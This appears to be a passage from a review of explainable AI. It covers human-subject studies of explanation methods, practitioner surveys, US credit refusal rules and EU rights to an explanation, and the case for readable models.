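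Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the model's coefficients distracted people from the apartment's strange layout, even though one of them, $350,000 per bathroom, might have exposed the mistake. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. A warning about unusual inputs may therefore help people catch errors more than a fuller account of the model does.

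The coefficients were a perfectly faithful explanation of the model. They helped people predict its output but not judge when it was wrong, which also requires knowledge of apartments. Tests that score explanations by how predictable they make a model, such as those on language models, don't measure whether the explanations help people judge when the model is wrong.

### Clinicians and wrong advice

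In medicine, the main question is whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A randomly chosen group of 226 saw the AI's predictions with heatmaps explaining them, and the other 231 saw only the predictions.

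According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the results, diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with an ordinary model and explanations than without AI. With a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The 4.4-point gain combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation. The biased-model result is a more direct test of whether a doctor who sees a heatmap in the wrong place will distrust the prediction.

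Heatmaps may add little to clinicians' accuracy even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons worked through the conditions in that order, so any improvement with practice would have favoured the heatmap.

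Other recent evidence is more favourable. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) reports on a randomised trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each examined 50 head scans for bleeding. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations drawn on the scan. The AI's advice was correct for 80% of the scans.

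When the advice was correct and came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times those without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who gets 75% of scans right alone would get about 85% right with this help. Readers were also more confident and rated annotated predictions as more useful than plain ones. They did not work significantly faster, possibly because checking the annotations took time.

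The ratio of 1.84 compares annotated advice with no advice, so it doesn't show how much the annotations helped beyond the prediction alone. It also covers only the scans on which the AI was right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that explanations improved accuracy, but it too tested only correct advice, and it acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance.

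An explanation that merely persuades people will raise accuracy whenever the advice is usually right. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time, and that clinicians follow it in 70% of cases, whether or not it is right. They are correct when they follow good advice or reject bad advice:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

If an explanation makes them follow the AI in 90% of cases, again whether or not it is right, the result is

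0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

The clinicians' accuracy rises by 12 points, although they are no better at telling good advice from bad. When the AI is wrong, their accuracy falls from 30% to 10%. Trials therefore need to report results for correct and incorrect advice separately.

The same arithmetic affects another finding from the brain-scan trial. Yesil reports that clinicians lost more net accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, and concludes that disbelief is the greater danger. But each clinician received correct advice on about 40 scans and wrong advice on only about ten. With a less accurate AI, accepting wrong advice could cause the larger loss.

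Annotations on a brain scan may also be easier to use than most explanations. A radiologist can look at the marked spot and judge whether there is blood, without needing to know how the model reached its prediction.

### How rarely researchers test counterfactuals on people

Researchers make many claims about what people find natural or useful in counterfactual methods, but few have checked them. In 2021, Keane and colleagues surveyed 117 papers describing 100 distinct methods. Only 36 of the papers (31%) included any study with people, 25 (21%) tested a specific method, and seven compared one method with another.

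The few available tests can contradict common assumptions. Keane and colleagues cite a series of studies by Förster and colleagues in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much better than those with one, although researchers usually want as few changes as possible.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, found user studies in only 11% of a later sample of 617 explainability papers, drawn from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. A language model classified the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 22 of the 25 answers they checked. The difference between this percentage and the earlier sample's doesn't measure a trend, because the newer sample covers every kind of explanation and leaves out the conferences on human-computer interaction where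 user studies are more common.

### Nearest or plausible counterfactuals

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested the assumption that plausible counterfactuals are better for people than nearest ones. They invented a game in which players feed a group of aliens leaves from five plants. More leaves of plant 2 make the group grow faster, but only if the meal has one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four of plant 5. Players don't know this rule. After every two of the 12 rounds, they see which meals would have worked better. Some players saw the nearest better meal that the search found, and the others saw a better meal from the model's training data, which counted as "plausible" in this experiment.

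The players who saw the nearest meals did better towards the end, by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12, although the researchers had expected the plausible meals to help more. The number of aliens in each round depends on the number in the previous one, so the two results are not independent, and an early advantage can grow. The researchers excluded players who rushed or gave careless answers, which left 74 of the 100 for the analysis.

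The group that saw the nearest meals played better, but its members could not reliably say which plants mattered. When asked, they made 2.9 correct judgements out of five on average, compared with 3.2 for the other group and 2.5 for guessing. The difference between the groups was not significant. Both groups gave similar ratings for how useful and usable they found the explanations, so a survey of opinions would not have revealed the difference in how well they played.

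Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a small change is easier to compare with the meal a player has just chosen. They also point out that newcomers to an alien world don't know which meals are normal there, so they can't judge plausibility. The result might be different for people with relevant knowledge, such as loan applicants, who know that debt can't be negative.

### Satisfaction and understanding

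Warren and colleagues measured what people learned separately from what they liked. Their 127 participants tested a simulated app that decided whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on units drunk, body weight, drinking time, sex and whether the stomach was full. Participants predicted the app's decision in 40 cases, with feedback after each, then judged 40 new cases without help.

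The feedback came in three versions. One group read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk one unit less. Another read causal statements, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". The control group read only that John was over the limit. The accuracy figures below cover both phases, and the satisfaction and trust figures are totals of several ratings:

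| Feedback | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points over the control group, or about two more correct answers in 40. The paper reports this effect as 0.22 standard deviations, although its averages and standard deviations imply nearly 0.6. Every group scored much closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to what someone who fully understood the app would score.

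The difference in accuracy between participants given counterfactual and causal explanations was less than one answer in 40 and not statistically significant. But participants rated counterfactual explanations much higher for satisfaction (by 0.76 standard deviations) and trust (by 0.88). A company that asked its customers to choose between the two would pick counterfactuals, with little evidence that they helped customers understand the app better. Causal explanations got lower average ratings than no explanation, perhaps because they only repeated a number that participants had already seen.

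Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. Participants who received rule-based explanations said they understood the system better, but they predicted its advice no more accurately than people without explanations. They also tended to follow the advice when it was wrong.

The alcohol experiment also compared two kinds of feature. Between the two phases, participants got better at cases decided by sex or a full stomach, which have only two possible values, but not at cases decided by units of alcohol, weight or drinking time. Warren and colleagues suggest that people would understand advice to change a credit score "from bad to good" better than advice to raise it from 3.4 to 4.6. However, the simpler advice leaves out how far the score has to rise.

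The improvement did not depend on which feedback people received, so it seems to have come from practice rather than from the explanations. The number of possible values may matter more than the type of feature, since drinking time had 60 values in the materials and weight had 36. In two follow-up experiments, with 136 and 211 participants, people again understood explanations about categorical features more easily. The researchers published an extended paper, *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems*, in 2024.

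### From short tasks to expert work

Short online experiments are good at isolating causes because researchers can assign people at random, keep the model fixed, vary only the explanation and compare every answer with a known truth. Researchers can also recruit enough people to detect small effects, as in the apartment experiments. The results can disprove a general claim, such as that seeing inside a model always helps people notice its mistakes.

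Experts' behaviour is harder to predict from such tasks. The alien game deliberately removed any advantage from prior knowledge, but a radiologist or credit officer relies on that knowledge to recognise a bad explanation. In the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The paper describes the link between experience and lower confidence in the model as strong, but the correlation was only −0.27, so experience accounts for about 7% of the variation in confidence.

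Experts can also misjudge when to follow advice. Practising clinicians did worse with the biased model, and in the brain-scan trial both radiologists and novices struggled to decide when to rely on the AI. These were controlled exercises, and Yesil notes that interruptions, fatigue and legal liability could make both kinds of error worse in a real emergency department.

How often the AI is wrong may matter too. A clinician who sees it give wrong advice on one scan in five has regular reminders to be careful. If it were wrong on only one scan in 500, the clinician might stop checking and miss that error, even with an accurate annotation on the screen.

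The alien game took about 14 minutes and the alcohol experiment about 28. Someone who uses the same model for months could learn its recurring faults and the meaning of its scores, or could stop reading the explanations altogether. Experiments lasting less than an hour can't show which is more likely.

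## Use in deployed systems: surveys, cases and legal duties

Practitioners can describe what happens over months of real work, although they may remember it too favourably. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. The others described what their organisations had tried or deployed.

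### Who uses explanations

The main readers of explanations were the engineers who built the models. They used feature attributions, most often Shapley values, to check before release that a model relied on sensible features. Loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators were the next most common readers. The people the models were used to judge hardly ever saw an explanation.

One company wanted to recognise drivers' facial expressions from video, but its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are often smiling. Engineers could see this kind of fault in the heatmaps for a single video, but they found no useful way to combine heatmaps over 100 million frames. A healthcare organisation hoped to use counterfactuals to flag errors in applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, and to tell applicants how to correct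 them, but there too the people who read the counterfactuals were engineers.

Organisations did not show explanations to customers because the explanations often contradicted experts in the field, some took too long to compute, and some might have let outsiders recover private data. Many organisations were also unsure what they wanted explanations for. One research scientist said that managers had strongly promoted explainability and that in some places it had become a formality.

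Most of the organisations that described their tools belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they may have been more careful than average. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation software, led the interviews with data scientists who did not yet have such software.

More recently, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a project in which they had used an explanation method. Feature attribution was the most popular choice, at 70.6%, but these 24 people spread their answers over 16 techniques. Respondents had mostly picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) or because it was popular (47.1%). Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it. They checked their explanations in different ways, and could give more than one answer:

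| How respondents checked explanations | Share |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks | 38.2% |
| Used quantitative measures | 35.3% |
| Did not test faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Ran user studies | 11.8% |

Of the respondents, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share had trouble explaining the results to end users. Yet 76.5% said the methods had helped significantly (44.1%) or moderately (32.4%).

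These answers are compatible. If an attribution points a developer to an odd feature and the developer then finds a bug in the data, the attribution has helped even if its scores were inaccurate. But people who don't check their explanations can't know how often the explanations have misled them. Understanding patterns in the data was one of the two most common aims, at 58.8%, and Ragodos and colleagues found SHAP and LIME unreliable for that use.

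With only 34 people, a share of 44% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points even if they had been sampled at random. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

Their review of 617 research papers helps explain why practitioners get so little guidance. Of these papers, 77% introduce new methods, but only 11% formally define what an explanation should achieve. Although 56% claim to test faithfulness, their tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. Only 18% of the papers concern feature attribution, while 31% study the concepts a network has learned and 19% study the computations inside it. Researchers at these conferences therefore work more on other methods than on feature attribution, the kind most of the surveyed practitioners used.

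### From a score to a refusal letter

Lenders are an exception to the rule that affected people see no explanation, at least in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) quotes Regulation B, which implements the act. The lender must state the principal reasons, and can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed the required score.

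Lenders usually choose from a fixed list of phrases called reason codes, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. A lender whose model has 50 features therefore has to reduce 50 attributions to about four phrases.

Under the commentary, a lender can choose the reasons for a scoring system's decision in two ways. It can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Any other method with substantially similar results is also acceptable. For a model that adds up points, both calculations are the same as interventional SHAP with the comparison group as the baseline.

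The choice can change the letter. The applicant in the loan example has an income of 30 and a debt of 10. Suppose that applicants who only just pass have an average income of 32 and an average debt of 6:

| Baseline | Attribution of income | Attribution of debt | First reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (40 and 8) | −5 | −2 | Income |
| Applicants who just passed (32 and 6) | −1 | −4 | Debt |

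The bank could justify either letter. The comparison with people who just passed seems more useful to the applicant, because it explains the 5 points the applicant needed for approval, while the comparison with all applicants explains a larger gap of 7 points.

An applicant who is told only that a feature accounts for some percentage of a decision cannot tell that the figure depends on a baseline. One organisation that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed supplied financial institutions with explanations in the form "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Customer-support staff could use these explanations, but applicants did not see them directly. In the loan example, income would account for 71% of the decision with one baseline and 20% with the other.

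How the bank groups features matters just as much. Suppose a larger model gives income −5, card balances −3 and personal loans −3. If the bank lists them separately, income comes first. If it combines the two debts under one code, "debt" scores −6 and moves ahead of income. Grouping can also hide a reason. If missed payments score −4 and a long credit history scores +3, a combined code for credit history scores only −1 and may not make the list, even though the missed payments lowered the applicant's score by 4 points.

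The commentary also requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. This is a good argument against using conditional SHAP for refusal letters, because it can attribute part of a decision to a feature that the model ignores.

The letter need not state how a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, "length of residence" is enough, without "too short". Most people can guess the direction for a simple scorecard, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an attribution can't reliably show it for a complex model. An applicant can therefore receive a lawful letter and still not know what to change, or by how much.

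Studies of credit models suggest that the order of the reasons is often unstable. Hwang and colleagues found that the top feature can change when Kernel SHAP runs again on the same case, so a bank could send the same applicant a different main reason. Near-ties between features probably cause most of these changes, so a letter with four unranked reasons would be more stable than one with a single reason. TreeSHAP avoids this random variation for tree ensembles, but the bank still has to choose the baseline and the groups.

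The organisation that worked with financial institutions compared Shapley values with LIME and found that LIME's explanations conflicted with human intuition. This is weak evidence against LIME, because intuition is a poor test of accuracy.

Regulation B remains binding, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has withdrawn its main guidance on how the regulation applies to algorithms. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau took the position that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, it added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, as part of what Steptoe, a law firm, describes as a wider withdrawal that included many documents interpreting the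 act or Regulation B.

The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation but left the rule unchanged. A lender still has to give specific principal reasons, whatever kind of model it uses. Chung and colleagues conclude from the wording of the rule that a lender can't use a black-box system unless the lender can isolate the main factors behind the output. It is now less certain how much proof of accuracy the bureau will expect from a lender that uses SHAP.

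### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although the couple filed joint tax returns. Other customers reported similar differences, and many suspected that the algorithm discriminated against women. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, denied this.

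The New York State Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination by sex. For the couples who had complained, the bank could point to differences in credit scores, debts, income or missed payments. Many customers had assumed that spouses who share their finances have the same credit standing, but the bank assessed each person's own record. The department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, which had made people suspicious.

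A standard list of reasons would not have told Heinemeier Hansson why his limit and his spouse's differed, because it compares one person with the average applicant or with applicants who barely qualified. An attribution using one spouse as the baseline for the other would have divided the difference between their limits among the model's inputs, but it would also have disclosed one spouse's financial records to the other.

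Even that comparison could not have settled whether the bank treated women unfairly. US lenders may not use sex as an input, so changing an applicant's sex would never change the output, and its interventional attribution would be zero. Other inputs could still affect women differently as a group. Looking for such a pattern requires comparing many applicants' results, as the New York department did.

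Federal law now gives less weight to evidence that a lending practice has unequal effects. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 to end claims based only on such effects. A claimant under the regulation must instead prove that the lender intentionally treated people differently because of a protected characteristic.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

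The Court of Justice of the European Union established a binding right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). Wachter and colleagues had found no such right in European law in 2017. In the case, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025), a summary by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, reports that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision.

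The right comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In its press release on the ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

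That suggestion is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed, but the court presented it as one possibility, not as a guarantee of compliance. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

This right covers decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, describes an earlier ruling by the same court, from 2023, on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court ruled that the agency's score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank and an agency therefore can't avoid the rules just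 by splitting the work between them.

Parliament and member states may still change the GDPR. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025 as part of a package of digital reforms. The AI part of the package became law in July 2026, and the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation after that, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

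For loans, the newer Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, goes further. Member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. Whenever a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also state their own view to a person at the lender and request a review. These rights apply even if an employee approves each refusal, because automated processing only has to be part of the assessment.

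### When Article 86 applies

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives people another right to an explanation. They can ask for a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems used for credit scoring, recruitment, school admissions, public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance.

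Wendehorst and Dorffner interpret the article more broadly than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, as covering any use of a system that can substantially influence the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision. But the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for consumer loans it may add little to the Consumer Credit Directive.

The date on which Article 86 of the EU's AI Act takes effect is hard to determine, but on its wording the article has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from that date to 2 December 2027. It did this by changing the date for the first three sections of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows that the act's general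 application date did not change.

Article 86 may have little practical effect before December 2027. The European Union postponed the provision that classifies systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk under Article 86. It also amended Article 111, which exempts operators of high-risk systems already in service when the high-risk rules begin, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such systems comply. A bank that refuses a loan in December 2026 could rely on either the postponement or Article 111. The opposing argument is that the legislators postponed specific sections and could have included Article 86.

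### Can these methods meet the duties?

Attributions suit the American rule better than counterfactuals do. The rule requires lenders to give principal reasons, and the methods in the commentary are attributions. For the refused loan applicant, the nearest counterfactual under the plain sum of changes alters only debt. A letter that gave debt as the sole reason would omit income, which has the larger attribution when the applicant is compared with all applicants. A lender could give several counterfactuals but would still need a way to decide which of the changed features were principal reasons.

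Counterfactuals suit the European court's suggestion better than attributions do. An applicant who reads "With 10 thousand more income, we would have approved the loan" learns how far a change in the data would have altered the result, which an attribution of −5 for income does not show.

A counterfactual still provides only part of what the court requires. It shows that income mattered but not whether the bank also used the applicant's postcode or shopping history. A fuller answer would list the data used, describe how the bank turns a score into a decision, and give several counterfactuals, each checked by running the actual model. Since the company must explain what it "actually applied", an explanation computed from an imitation of the model looks risky. The court also wants the person to be able to challenge the decision, which is harder to achieve because a counterfactual seldom shows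 that a decision was wrong.

Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision, which neither method can provide. That role depends on how staff use the score, including how often they overrule it and what else they consider. A bank can explain this only from its own procedures and records.

Chung and colleagues fear that companies will treat such duties as box-ticking and produce a legally acceptable document instead of a scientifically sound one. Lenders have room to do this because they can choose whichever baseline and grouping produce the least embarrassing reasons. Regulators could limit that freedom by requiring lenders to fix these choices in advance and record them. However, only three of the 34 practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed named regulatory compliance as a goal of using explanations.

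### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations of black boxes. She reasons that a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so people could use the explanation instead. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and nobody can be sure which ones.

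This objection is strongest against methods that imitate a model, such as LIME or a small decision tree fitted to a neural network. It is weaker against a counterfactual, which is a limited claim that anyone with access to the model can check. Exact SHAP values are also correct measurements of a precisely defined quantity, though readers may want to know a different one.

Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. For tables of data with meaningful features, she finds that the difference is often negligible once analysts have prepared the data carefully. Her best-known example concerns the reoffending tool COMPAS. On data from Florida, a short list of rules predicted new arrests about as well:

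1. Predict an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
3. Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The example shows that a secret, complicated tool can have no advantage over simple rules that fit on a card. COMPAS is right only about two-thirds of the time, though, so the example doesn't show that simple rules can match the best possible model. A 2018 contest provided a more direct test for lending. The credit-scoring company FICO asked teams to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model, which predicted repayment about as well as the black boxes the team tried.

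There is also a theoretical argument for simple models. Rudin had found with Fisher and Dominici that many different models often predict almost equally well, and the larger this collection is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. But the argument doesn't guarantee that a simple one exists for any particular dataset. In Thackshanaramana's comparison, for instance, logistic regressions were somewhat less accurate than tree ensembles, though a generalised additive model, which is also readable, might have closed some of the gap. Even one percentage point of accuracy could be worth a great deal of money to a bank with millions of loans, so each lender would have to measure the difference on its own data.

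A readable model shows exactly what it computes, but some difficulties with explanations remain. The two-feature loan model is fully readable, yet the main reason for the refusal still depends on whom the bank compares the applicant with. People can also misread the weights, and in the apartment experiments, seeing the coefficients did not help participants notice a bad prediction. A published scorecard would let applicants work out their own counterfactuals, though lenders might object that it also helps competitors and people who want to game the score.

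The main reply to Rudin today is that nobody knows how to build a readable version of a large language model. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts much of Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but notes that no decision tree can replace such a model. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer readable models where they are feasible but acknowledge that language models and many other modern systems have no known readable design, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

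Leonelli proposes dividing the work between a language model and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities. The language model would extract the relevant facts from an applicant's documents, such as employment status, income and residence, and the network would draw the conclusion. Experts would design the network in advance, and a person refused a benefit could challenge a particular link in it. Leonelli acknowledges that converting free text into the network's fixed variables remains an unsolved problem. If the language model misread a payslip, the network could reach the wrong conclusion even though its reasoning was clear.

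Even so, the reply to Rudin applies to fewer tasks under this proposal. A bank may need a language model to read a letter from an employer, but the same model need not decide on the loan. Once the income and debts are in a table, the bank can use a readable scorecard for the decision and let the applicant check the extracted figures for mistakes. The reply is much stronger for tasks whose output is text, such as answering a medical question or drafting a legal argument, because they have no short table of facts that a scorecard could use.
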